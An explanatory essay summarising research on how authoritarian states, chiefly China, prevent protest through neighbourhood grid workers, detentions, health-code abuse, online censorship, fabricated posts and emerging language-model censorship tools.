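Neighbourhood agents do much of the work that does not need a police officer. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) lists nine job titles for them, including grid officer and "key population correction officer", whose job is to watch former prisoners and people who have protested. Local governments advertise these posts on their websites. The agents are not formal government employees, so they can lose pay or their job if they perform badly.

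According to Guo, visiting agents reassure discontented people, promise to look into the problem, and warn those who resist about the consequences. They can do this well because they know what a family wants and fears. Much of the rest of the job is routine. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* describes grid managers dealing with street lamps, giving free haircuts and arranging the certificates residents need to claim pensions or unemployment benefits. These services give agents an ordinary reason to call, and presumably some leverage, because few people want to quarrel with whoever handles their pension papers.

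If the agent has no leverage over someone, officials can look for a person who does. Chinese local governments have sent relatives and state employees to persuade protesters to stop, sometimes making clear that the relative's own job depends on the result. Political scientists call this relational repression. It is hard for outsiders to measure because the police arrest nobody and the protester appears to have changed their mind.

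Afterwards the agent reports back. Many of the neighbourhoods where Guo did interviews score agents each month on a ten-point scale. An agent loses one point for failing to visit the "key population", and one each for neglecting population records, patrol logs and propaganda work. An agent loses two to five points for failing to settle a complaint or prevent collective action, which can be more than the penalty for neglecting all the routine duties together. This gives agents a strong reason to settle disputes, or to hide the ones they can't settle.

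Guo finds that both cameras and agents reduce protests, but that only having more agents makes complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Agents, unlike cameras, can promise to pursue an employer for unpaid wages. Guo's essay doesn't report the size of these effects. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) links facial recognition to fewer protests but finds no reliable link between protests and the number of cameras.

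### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, depositors planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Those who scanned a Zhengzhou code on arrival found that their own health codes had turned red, which meant quarantine, although they had no known contact with the virus.

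An official inquiry that month found that local officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Of these depositors, 871 were not in Zhengzhou and had scanned pictures of Zhengzhou codes that others sent them. The authorities punished five officials.

The method was cheap because it needed no officers at the station. Officials also didn't have to pick out the few likely protesters from the whole population, because they had a list of people who had lost money. But the method was easy to spot. Depositors compared phones, saw that the red codes were linked to their bank accounts rather than to the virus, and told journalists.

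It did not end the dispute either. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away. Regulators made a concession only after this protest, announcing within days that they would start repaying customers, beginning with those who had the smallest deposits.

### Detention before a sensitive date

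Police can predict the timing of some protests more easily than they can trace the organisers. The anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is 4 June, and the dates of Party congresses are published. Such dates are focal points, meaning that people can converge on them without arranging anything. In Granovetter's terms, someone who would join a protest only if others did has more reason to expect others on 4 June than on an ordinary day. Police can therefore prepare for these dates without intercepting an announcement.

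Rory Truex studied this pattern in China in 2019. According to Xu's summary, Truex shows that the government anticipates such events and represses people beforehand to reduce dissent. Officials do not need to hold anyone for long, because the risk falls again once the date has passed. Detention is therefore less of a burden on the state when a protest is most likely, which is also when a regime following the blocking cutoff would act.

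Truex and Xu both used a database of political prisoners kept by a US government commission on China. The database relies on names that human rights groups collect and probably misses many of the mildest measures, such as a weekend of house arrest or a compulsory "holiday" with police escorts, so it likely understates the amount of prevention around these dates. Some of the detentions may also be responses to dissidents becoming more active as an anniversary approaches.

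Police in Moscow can wait until someone is travelling before they act. Sfera, the city's facial recognition system, alerts officers at a metro station when it matches a passenger to a watchlist. On Russia Day, 12 June 2022, a few months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police stopped dozens of people in the metro. They have often held people for only a few hours, which is long enough for any protest to end. The metro suits this work because passengers come through the gates one at a time and officers are already there. Police have also used metro cameras to find people after a protest, as in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, which reached the European Court of Human Rights.

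### The Fengqiao experience

Detaining people leaves their grievance in place. The Chinese leadership's preferred alternative is the "Fengqiao experience", named after a township in Zhejiang province. Patricia Thornton's *Going Xianzhong Mode* (2025) traces it to a 1963 report by the minister of public security, Xie Fuzhi. Xie told the national legislature that Fengqiao had dealt with its class enemies by having neighbours identify, criticise and watch them, without rounding anyone up. Mao endorsed the model. It faded after his death, and Xi Jinping revived it in 2013.

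The slogan of China's "Fengqiao experience" is that small matters should not leave the village, big ones should not leave the township, and nobody should pass conflicts up to higher authorities. In the modern version, neighbourhood officials mediate disputes between residents, employers and developers, with help from volunteers and digital records. Since 2019 some counties have also put petition offices, mediators and court staff in one centre.

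Resolving complaints could prevent protests in a way that watching people cannot, but the officials who hear the complaints may lack the power to resolve them. Huan He interviewed more than 60 officials in 2022 and 2023 in an industrial district of a large eastern city and found that this was often the case. Subdistrict and community offices had primary responsibility for more than half of all types of complaint, and for over 85% of the types concerning petitions and stability. But district departments kept most of the power to inspect workplaces and enforce the law.

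One community office asked the district education bureau for help with a case about an illegal kindergarten. The bureau told the office to handle it alone, so staff used personal connections to pressure the kindergarten until the case was settled. Another office asked a district department to use its legal powers but received a letter ordering it to fix the problem by a deadline.

The government has tried to fix this with a scheme called "whistle-blowing", in which a neighbourhood office can summon a district department to the scene. One subdistrict official complained that a department had sent a random employee to take a photograph as proof of attendance. Departments lose little if mediation fails, because the failure counts mainly against the neighbourhood office in evaluations. They are also short of staff, and one district employee pointed out that a department cannot send its few experts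 to every community that calls.

Thornton cites a study of one county where grid workers and other local staff referred nearly 50 disputes for mediation. Only 14 ended in an agreement.

He finds that district departments cooperate more readily in sensitive periods and when a complaint involves many people. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it gives people with unresolved complaints a reason to recruit others or to complain just before an important meeting. He argues that people may turn to disruptive tactics when approved channels fail them, which would leave higher officials with more of the trouble that the Fengqiao model is meant to keep from reaching them.

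### Looking for troubled people after 2024

On 11 November 2024 a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, killing at least 35. Police said he was angry about his divorce settlement. Five days later a former student stabbed eight people to death in Wuxi. Xi told officials to control risks at their source, and the Ministry of Public Security ordered them to follow the Fengqiao experience.

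Zhuhai's authorities then told staff to screen for people with "four no's and five losses". The four no's were no spouse, no child, no job or stable income, and no property. The losses included failed investments, frustrations in life, bad relationships and mental disorders. Thornton calls such categories broad and poorly defined, which seems fair because "frustrations in life" could apply to most adults.

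In one part of Suzhou, 3,800 officials, police, grid workers and others registered 81,000 residents and found 83 people with "five losses", including 48 listed because of bad investments and 15 with a diagnosed mental disorder. If the same rate held across China, about 1.4 million people would be on such lists. Researchers counted 17 publicly reported mass attacks in 2024. Even if every attacker had already been on a list, only about one in 80,000 listed people would have carried out an attack. Censorship probably hides some attacks, but the true number would have to be many times higher for the lists to be a good guide to who is dangerous.

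The screening also covered people whom local governments already considered troublesome. In Huicheng, a township in Guangdong, staff investigated 39 people who had petitioned or been involved in "stability incidents" and labelled 15 of them as having five losses. In a district of Jinan, grid workers, auxiliary police and party activists went door to door, assessed people's mental health on the spot, and confiscated knives and household chemicals from those they considered risky. Grid workers rarely have written authority to confiscate anything.

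Nanchang, a city in the south-east, went further in 2023. It sorted its "key population" by colour, with red for people who had serious criminal records, had caused trouble or had missed compulsory supervision visits. Retirees and people with five losses were orange. The city's camera network searched for the faces of people in the red group every half-hour. One police station reported that the scheme had led to "zero trouble", but it was assessing its own performance.

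This attention may make neighbourhoods feel less safe. Thornton cites a nationally representative survey from 2018 in which intensive neighbourhood policing was associated with worse views of the police and less trust in community institutions. The survey predates the 2024 screening, which added a label that many residents mocked online.

### Why agents shirk, and how cities watch them

The people who carry out this work often do it badly or not at all. The Diplomat (2023) describes guards at Shanghai subway stations who glanced into half-open bags without trying to see what was inside, and who stopped checking at rush hour and hurried passengers past the scanner. Protest prevention is in some ways a worse job than checking bags, since it combines tedious record-keeping with the occasional risk of confronting angry people. Money is short too. Some grid workers have gone unpaid for six months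 or more, according to Thornton, and local governments have recruited food delivery riders as part-time helpers in exchange for free meals and drinks.

Supervisors see a worker's report but not the visit itself. Suppose that skipping a patrol saves a worker effort worth 30 yuan, but the worker loses 100 yuan in pay if caught. If supervisors check one patrol in ten, skipping costs 10 yuan on average, so the worker stays at home. If a tracker catches nine missed patrols in ten, skipping costs 90 yuan on average, so the worker goes.

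Chinese cities have bought equipment that does roughly this. Grid workers must carry phones that track them by GPS and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Cities also use body cameras and "smart platforms" that process the results. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, calls this surveillance of both citizens and the people who watch them a "two-layer panopticon". The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises the research.

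Zhang's team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to study how protests in Chinese cities related to purchases of two kinds of surveillance, mass surveillance of citizens and digital monitoring of the government's own frontline staff. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced digital monitoring of grid workers. The two kinds of surveillance operate independently and each can reduce protest, though Zhang says they may also strengthen each other. Zhang argues that monitoring staff appeals to rulers because it is cheaper, easier to introduce and more acceptable to the public than monitoring everyone.

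The summary does not include the size of the fall in protests, which could be marginal or major. A contract shows that a city bought a system, but not that anyone looked at the data. Cities also do not buy these systems at random. A government that starts tracking its grid workers may also be hiring more of them, putting more police on the street or settling more complaints, any of which could reduce protests even if the trackers had little effect.

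Zhang's claim that the government has solved the shirking problem is therefore hard to accept in full. GPS shows where a worker stood, but not whether they rang the bell, listened, or wrote down what they heard. Lazy or dishonest reports are still unlikely to be caught, and a fine does little to deter someone whose wages are months late. Even with trackers, grid workers also lack the power to close an illegal kindergarten.

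Developers are trying to check more of what workers submit. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Huawei patent in which a neural network works out exactly where a grid worker's photograph was taken and can turn the scene into a 3D model. Another firm, Inspur, has proposed software to find patterns in the events workers report. A language model could probably also detect when a worker had filed nearly the same account of 40 different visits. It is unclear whether any city uses these designs.

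### What better information did to local budgets

Xu's theory is that once governments can identify their opponents, they arrest more people and spend less on co-optation, meaning the welfare and public services that win general goodwill. Xu tested this in China's roughly 3,000 counties, whose leaders control their own budgets and whose careers depend on keeping order.

About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and some 280 had not. Xu measured how spending changed in the counties of the early group and subtracted the change elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any national trend and lasting differences between counties, such as some having always been richer.

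Using data from 1994 to 2007, Xu estimates that counties in the early group spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Controlling for the previous year's spending lowers the estimate to 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Weighting the comparison counties so that their earlier trends match those of the early group gives 6.9%. These figures exclude the project's own costs, because the central government paid most of them.

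For arrests, Xu studied a later phase that installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012, and used records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. An average county had 0.13 detentions a year, and the pilot counties had about 0.1 more, so the number almost doubled. This amounts to only around 60 extra detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

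Counties with the first phase spent about 29 million yuan more on security than they would have done without it, but 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture, with no clear change in education. These are differences in growth, so welfare budgets may still have risen. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the extra security spending. Xu takes this as a sign that officials were choosing to spend less on co-optation, and were not simply short of money after paying the police.

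The results on public services are more mixed. Counties that piloted the cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and grew 4.7% less grain than expected, but the numbers of welfare centres and pupils did not clearly change. Grain output is an odd measure of co-optation because it also falls when a town spreads over farmland, and counties chosen for city cameras may have been growing quickly. Xu adjusts for population, land area and industry, which helps but may not remove the problem.

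The comparison also depends on Xu's use of the ministry's awards for excellent work on the project to identify the early group. Prefectures that won awards may have had unusually capable police and might have raised their security budgets anyway. Spending trends in the two groups were similar before 2006, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The gap in political detentions had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that officials may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which explanation is right. The spending data end in 2007, six years before Xi revived the Fengqiao experience, so they cannot show whether the later pressure to settle complaints has shifted any spending back towards welfare.

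## Content control: what is deleted, what is left up, and why

Visits and detentions reach people officials already suspect, while content control affects everyone else by changing what they can learn about each other. In Kuran's account of revolutions, people decide whether to join a protest partly by guessing how many others will. A government that deletes news of a protest keeps their estimates low without changing anyone's private opinion.

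Researchers have studied this most closely in China, although their best measurements come from 2011 to 2014.

### From writing a post to losing it

The Chinese state holds platforms responsible for what their users publish, and can fine a company or shut it down for breaking its censorship guidelines. Company staff therefore do most of the censoring. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reported that individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that the government had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors.

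The political scientist Gary King and two co-authors later set up their own Chinese social media site, closed to anyone outside the team, to learn how censors work. *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes how they bought a web address, rented a server and installed one of the country's most popular forum packages. As customers, they could ask the software company's support staff, whose job was to answer such questions, how to satisfy the authorities. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the team estimated that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors in all.

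When a user submits a post, the software either publishes it immediately or holds it for review. It usually holds a post because it contains a word on the site's keyword list, but the site's owner can also set it to hold posts based on the author, internet address or time of day. A censor normally reads a held post within a day or two, then publishes or deletes it. Censors also read posts that were published immediately, and delete most of those they object to within 24 hours. They may also block the user's account.

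Keyword lists work badly. Users get around them with puns, such as writing "river crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese, to mock the official policy of a "harmonious society". The lists also catch praise along with criticism, because both use the same sensitive words. When King and colleagues submitted 1,200 posts to 100 sites, 66 of the sites held at least some of them for review. The sites held 40% of the posts, and 63% of those never appeared. If anything, the software held more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. Human censors then corrected its mistakes, so the lists had almost no influence on whether censors treated posts about protests more harshly than others.

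Government-run sites held back the most posts. King and colleagues think this is because a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose their job immediately, while a private company needs lively discussion to attract users.

Machine classifiers are trained on examples that people have labelled, and they classify whole posts instead of checking single words. Yang tested one company's classifier on Weibo posts and found that it became less accurate during political crises.

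### Companies that bury posts

Hospitals and county governments often pay companies to deal with unwelcome posts about them on platforms they don't run. Demand for these services grew after a 2016 central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that propaganda offices, police, universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus have since routinely bought software that tracks online discussion of them and warns when criticism starts to spread. Officials have a personal reason to pay, because an incident that escalates can damage their careers.

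The political scientist Lynette Ong says the companies detect sensitive words, flood platforms with propaganda and suppress troublesome posts, while letting some discussion continue. In *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, Ong (2026) puts the industry's size at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and argues that it makes China's censorship more precise than the state could manage alone. The evidence comes largely from more than 3,000 government procurement documents, which Ong, Nie and Lee (2026) analysed in *Outsourcing Surveillance*, along with interviews with about a dozen people involved. Like the surveillance contracts, these documents don't show how well the services worked.

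Some contracts are for people as well as software. ChinaFile found officials asking companies to supply "Internet Public Opinion Analysts" and "Internet Commenters". Other contractors sell software for managing the commenters an office already has. One product, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, decide when and where comments should appear, and track who posted them. A rival product mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance, so these offices apparently have trouble with shirking, as the managers of grid workers do.

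No supplier dominates the market, which Ohlberg describes as a crowded mix of local firms, listed companies and offshoots of state media such as the *People's Daily*. Thousands of offices therefore decide separately what to suppress. A hospital that buys such a service probably cares more about complaints against its doctors than about preventing an uprising.

### What the censors deleted in 2011

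For their first study, King and colleagues collected posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They sorted the posts into 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. A topic's sensitivity was a poor predictor of deletion. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, 17% on moderately sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive.

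The researchers then looked for bursts, or short jumps in discussion of a topic, and identified the event behind each of the 87 they found. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred up the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past.

For each burst of posts on a topic, the researchers took the share that censors deleted and subtracted the share they deleted at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, such as riots, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Censors were therefore no stricter than usual when people argued about power prices or education reform.

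Supporting the government made no measurable difference to a post's chance of being deleted. King and colleagues examined posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about demolished housing. Censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side on these events, whichever side it was, but about 10% of those on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. They left up a post that called a city government in Shaanxi province shameless and greedy, and another that complained that the Communist Party had broken a 60-year-old promise of democracy. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for lost homes.

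Chinese censors also cracked down on a nonpolitical rumour. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because they had heard that its iodine would protect them from radiation. The posts did not criticise anyone, but they were prompting crowds to act without the government's direction.

The censors in this study seemed to delete everything about an event that might bring people together, including factual reports and condemnations. The study is often summarised as showing that censors allow criticism and delete calls to protest, which is slightly wrong. Deleting everything about an event is easier to do consistently than judging whether each post might inspire someone to act.

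There were two exceptions. Censors deleted pornography and criticism of the censors themselves at a high rate all the time.

### Planting posts to test the rule

In 2011, researchers could collect only posts that had appeared, however briefly, so their data missed anything that a site held and never published. If sites had been holding most of the criticism, the censors would have looked more tolerant than they were.

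King and colleagues therefore ran an experiment between April and July 2013. They opened accounts on 100 sites, including the three largest services of the Twitter type. In three rounds, native Chinese speakers wrote posts for and against the government about events in the news. Four of the events had collective action potential:

- a protest over farmland taken for a golf course, in which villagers seized the local Party secretary
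- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire
- a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people
- an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment

Other posts were about subjects such as a rental tax or fines for driving through yellow lights. In a typical round, each account was randomly assigned either to support the government on one of the four events and criticize it on another subject, or to do the reverse.

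Writing about one of the four events raised a post's chance of deletion by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Censors were no more likely to delete criticism than praise, even when the criticism named leaders. They also did not single out posts about protests outside mainland China, about campaigns that took place only online, or about Tibet and Xinjiang when nothing was happening there.

The experiment assigned posts to accounts at random, so it is much better evidence of what caused the deletions than the 2011 study. But it covers only four protest-related events in one spring and summer, and it used new accounts and posts of 100 to 200 characters. The censors may well treat a critic with a million followers differently, since that person could gather a crowd around almost any complaint.

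### Fabricated posts

The government also adds posts. Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had long believed that the state paid people to defend it in online arguments. These people are popularly called the "50-cent party", after the rumoured fee for each post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to get credit for them.

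King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from the emails. Over 99% came from more than 200 government bodies, including the tax and sports bureaus and a court. They found no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents a post, or any extra pay.

They then sorted these posts into five categories and compared their content with what people expected. One category, cheerleading, includes patriotic slogans and messages thanking revolutionary heroes.

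| Posts | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions, without argument | Factual reports | Argument | Taunting foreign countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people whom other users accused of being commenters, 2010–2015 | 5% | 22% | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| In the leaked emails | 80% | 14% | Very few | Almost none | Almost none |
| By Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% | None found |
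| By suspected commenters in 100 counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

Users were therefore usually wrong about who the commenters were. The people they accused were mostly arguing, and real commenters almost never did.

The posts came in bursts, some soon after unrest. After deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the Zhanggong office sent round an email about the incident at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it had reported to its superiors that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and Xi Jinping's slogan of the "China Dream". King and colleagues conclude that the aim is to change the subject, since an argument would keep people talking about the riot. This seems likely, but they did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, honoured fallen heroes around a spring festival for remembering the dead. It may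 have been meant to distract people at a sensitive time, or it may have been holiday propaganda.

The last row of the table depends on a rule for identifying commenters outside Zhanggong. The researchers picked accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. This could also include genuine government supporters with few followers, so the researchers sent private messages asking account holders whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of the suspected commenters who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of a random sample of other users. Only 6.5% of people replied, but the close match between the first two groups is good support for the rule.

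The study's most famous figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is much less certain, because it scales one district up to the whole country:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from one year. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that existed only for this work, and only 202 were in the emails. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts.
2. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, which makes 0.531 posts per user.
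3. Applying that rate to about 20 million users in the surrounding province, Jiangxi, gives 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million users gives 0.7255 posts per user, and China had about 618 million users, which makes 448 million posts.

The third step uses about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the fourth uses 14.68 million. Using 20 million in both would give about 330 million posts. If Zhanggong is typical, hundreds of millions is a reasonable reading of the evidence. King and colleagues estimate that about 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, where users wrote some 80 billion posts a year. That is about one in 380 posts on those sites. Their figure of "one in 178" seems to include the posts on government sites as well.

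### How much criticism is really allowed

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) make the most direct challenge to the 2013 study in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They point out that a significant share of the study's posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public to comment on policy proposals. Leaving up complaints that the government requested doesn't show that it tolerates complaints in general. They conclude that the study's thesis should be more conservative, but they don't reject it.

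The type of criticism also matters. Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) reports a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals. They were inclined to allow complaints about the government's performance, such as bad public services, and to block anything that questioned the Party's right to lead. They were far more likely to block posts that did both. The sample is small, and respondents may act differently at work. But the distinction could explain why King and colleagues found that so much abuse of city governments was left up.

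The 2013 experiment partly addresses this, because the researchers wrote the posts themselves and no campaign had asked for them. The finding that censors treat posts about protests more harshly than criticism therefore looks solid for its time. The claim that criticism makes no difference to whether a post is deleted is weaker, and may also be out of date, because China tightened its media controls after 2013.

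Some recent deletions fit poorly with the old rule that criticism is tolerated. According to an archive summarised by HRIC, one of the most heavily censored topics in April 2026 was the reaction to an article by the Ministry of State Security, which blamed foreign organisations for promoting "lying flat", the habit among young people of doing as little work as they can. Users replied that the economy was to blame, and many of their replies disappeared. Censors also suppressed coverage of a knife attack in Shenyang, although neither topic was a protest. In 2025 police arrested 97 Tibetans for livestreaming and posting videos in Tibetan. Nobody counted the complaints that stayed up, so these cases don't give a rate of deletion, but the rule is no longer a safe description of Chinese censorship.

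### What a ruler loses by deleting

A ruler who leaves criticism up learns which officials people hate. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has similarly argued that a march is a more credible sign of serious problems than a complaint, because people who march risk their jobs and their freedom. A regime that tolerates small protests about wages or land can find the angriest places, buy off the protesters or punish the local officials, and reserve force for movements that spread. China's central government likewise expects local officials to handle protests case by case, with concessions as well as arrests.

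Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) applies the idea to newspapers. A report on a corrupt mayor helps the central government discipline the mayor, but it also shows readers how bad things are. In his model, the regime adjusts how much reporting it permits to the level of social tension. If, for illustration, exposing the mayor brings the regime 2 units of benefit and an uprising would do it 100 units of harm, it should allow the report only if that adds less than two percentage points to the chance of an uprising. The same report might add half a point in a calm year, when the newspaper can print it, and five points in a tense year, when the censor should stop it. An extension of the model suggests that the internet could make newspapers less free, because the regime may tighten its control over them when information it cannot control starts to reach the public.

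Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests, which helped to predict protests. They found even more posts alleging corruption, and these predicted later charges against particular people. A government could use both kinds of post to decide where to send police and which officials to investigate.

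A high rate of deletion can still leave millions of posts about protests online, so the surviving posts do not necessarily contradict King and colleagues. If users wrote 20 million such posts and censors removed 80%, four million would remain, about the number Qin and colleagues identified. King and colleagues' 2013 study also left out Weibo and similar services, where censors may have been more lenient.

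The state can still read a deleted post if the platform keeps a copy, but it loses the posts that people don't write next time and the replies that would have shown whether others had the same complaint. Censorship by local offices is a more serious problem for the central government, because a county that pays a company to suppress complaints about its own officials hides them from Beijing as well as from its residents. King and colleagues noticed that censors were much more likely to delete the salt rumour on local sites than on national ones, which is some evidence that local censors follow their own priorities.

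### Protests that spread through Weibo

The posts that a government leaves up also inform the public. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) studied whether news on Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from one city to another. They collected records of thousands of events between 2006 and 2017 from sources outside mainland China, since no official source lists them. The protest data came from Radio Free Asia's Chinese website.

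Weibo's effect is hard to isolate because cities with many ties on Weibo also have other ties. Their residents phone and visit each other, and if both cities have the same industry, workers in both may go unpaid in the same month. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how far protests spread between the same cities before Weibo opened in August 2009, and removed this from their estimate for the later period. They measured the strength of Weibo ties by how often people in one city had recently reposted posts from the other on unrelated subjects.

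Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34% of its average level. For strikes, the figure was 21%. The effect was strongest between similar events, such as strikes in the same industry. But an anti-corruption protest could also set off an environmental one, and the total effect between different kinds of event was larger because there were so many more events of other kinds.

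Weibo's effect on the largest protest waves was even greater. Just before Weibo opened, the biggest wave of protests in a single week affected cities with about 4% of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 this share would have reached 6% without Weibo and nearly 15% with it. They estimate a 5% chance of a wave affecting cities with at least 22% of the population.

Almost none of the posts told people where or when to meet, because censors removed such details. Most explained what had caused a protest and expressed anger or sympathy. Readers may have concluded that the authorities were tolerating protests that week or would struggle to punish everyone at once, or they may just have become angry themselves. Qin and colleagues argue that censors therefore cannot both keep the useful information and stop protests from spreading.

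That conclusion applies to the censorship of 2009 to 2013, when Weibo was growing fast and still left up millions of posts about protests. The study compares Weibo with no Weibo, so it does not show how much further protests would have spread if censors had deleted nothing. A regime that deleted more could presumably reduce the spread of protests, but would learn less about its officials.

### Censorship with language models

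In 2013 King and colleagues thought no known software could match the accuracy of human censors. Software could find every post containing a town's name, but a person had to separate the posts about a riot there from those about its lychee harvest. Language models can now make that distinction.

A model could save a great deal of labour by reading every post and leaving people only the doubtful cases. Weibo users were posting about 100 million messages a day by the end of 2012. A frontline censor who checks 10,000 items a day is already rushing, and at that pace it would take 10,000 censors to read each day's messages once.

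The clearest sign that someone in China has been working on using language models to detect sensitive content is a dataset that NetAskari found on an unprotected server and TechCrunch reported in March 2025. It held about 133,000 pieces of text, with instructions for a model to flag anything sensitive about politics, social life or the military. The examples included complaints about police who extorted money from businesspeople, reports of rural poverty and comments on Taiwan. Some of these resemble the complaints about government performance that censors often left up in 2011. But it is unclear who built the dataset or whether any platform used it. A system that flags a post may also pass it to an analyst instead of deleting it.

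In *The party's AI*, a broader survey published in December 2025 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) cover 2023 to 2025, including the censorship of images and what they call the industrialisation of online information control. They tested Chinese language models on 200 politically sensitive images and found several layers of censorship, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*, which also mentions AI systems that scan and delete online content within seconds. The image test matters because a photograph of a banner can get past a list of forbidden words. However, it measured what chatbots would say about a picture, not what platforms delete.

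Chatbots also allow control without deletion, because they can leave information out of their answers. DeepZang, a Tibetan-language AI platform that China launched in 2026, gives answers on Tibet and religion that follow the official position, according to HRIC. A reader who asks it about a protest would see no notice that anything had been removed.

Language models could also change the fabricated posts. King and colleagues looked for automated posting in Zhanggong and found none. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, show it experimenting with systems that write and post comments, repost, and like posts without a human operator. Ohlberg judges that fully automatic systems are still mostly in testing and that human operators remain central to most products. If these systems come into use, the Chinese government could more easily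 answer individual critics, which it seems to have avoided when civil servants had to write every post.

### Switching off the network

A government that cannot sort dangerous posts from harmless ones quickly enough can shut down the internet altogether, as Iran did in 2026. A shutdown stops organisers from reaching their followers, but it also stops card payments and deliveries, alerts everyone that something is wrong, and deprives the police of messages they could have read.

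The political scientist Anita Gohdes has studied this loss of information in Syria's civil war. *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compares the dates of internet blackouts with daily records of killings, and shows that government forces killed significantly more people during blackouts. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes used software to sort records of killings into targeted ones, aimed at a particular person, and indiscriminate ones. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killings, and areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. Gohdes's explanation is that the government used the internet to identify opponents, and without it had less idea whom to attack. These patterns come from a war, and a regime may cut a town's network because it already plans to shell the town. Still, they suggest that a government loses a way to identify opponents when it disconnects people,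 and that leaving the network on is not a sign of restraint.

Blocking a single service can also lead its users to other censored sites. In September 2014, while protesters were occupying parts of Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that millions of people responded by getting VPNs. Most had been using Instagram for ordinary reasons, but a VPN opens every blocked site, so some went on to join Twitter and Facebook, read forbidden political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists.

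Deleting posts a few at a time is less likely to have this effect, because people don't miss posts they never saw. Someone who loses an app they use every day has an immediate reason to find a way around the block. The Instagram result probably depends on people already using the app habitually, so blocking a new service before it becomes popular should provoke much less evasion. An ordinary VPN also does not work during a complete shutdown, since it needs an internet connection.

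## How being watched changes what people say and do

Surveillance can prevent a protest without officials visiting or arresting anyone if people who feel watched stop talking about politics. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech or assembly because they fear being watched or punished. But some people carry on in ways that are harder to trace, and others become angry enough to join a protest they would otherwise have ignored.

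### Who goes quiet

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes an experiment in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's government makes people register SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 it briefly forced internet users to install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic.

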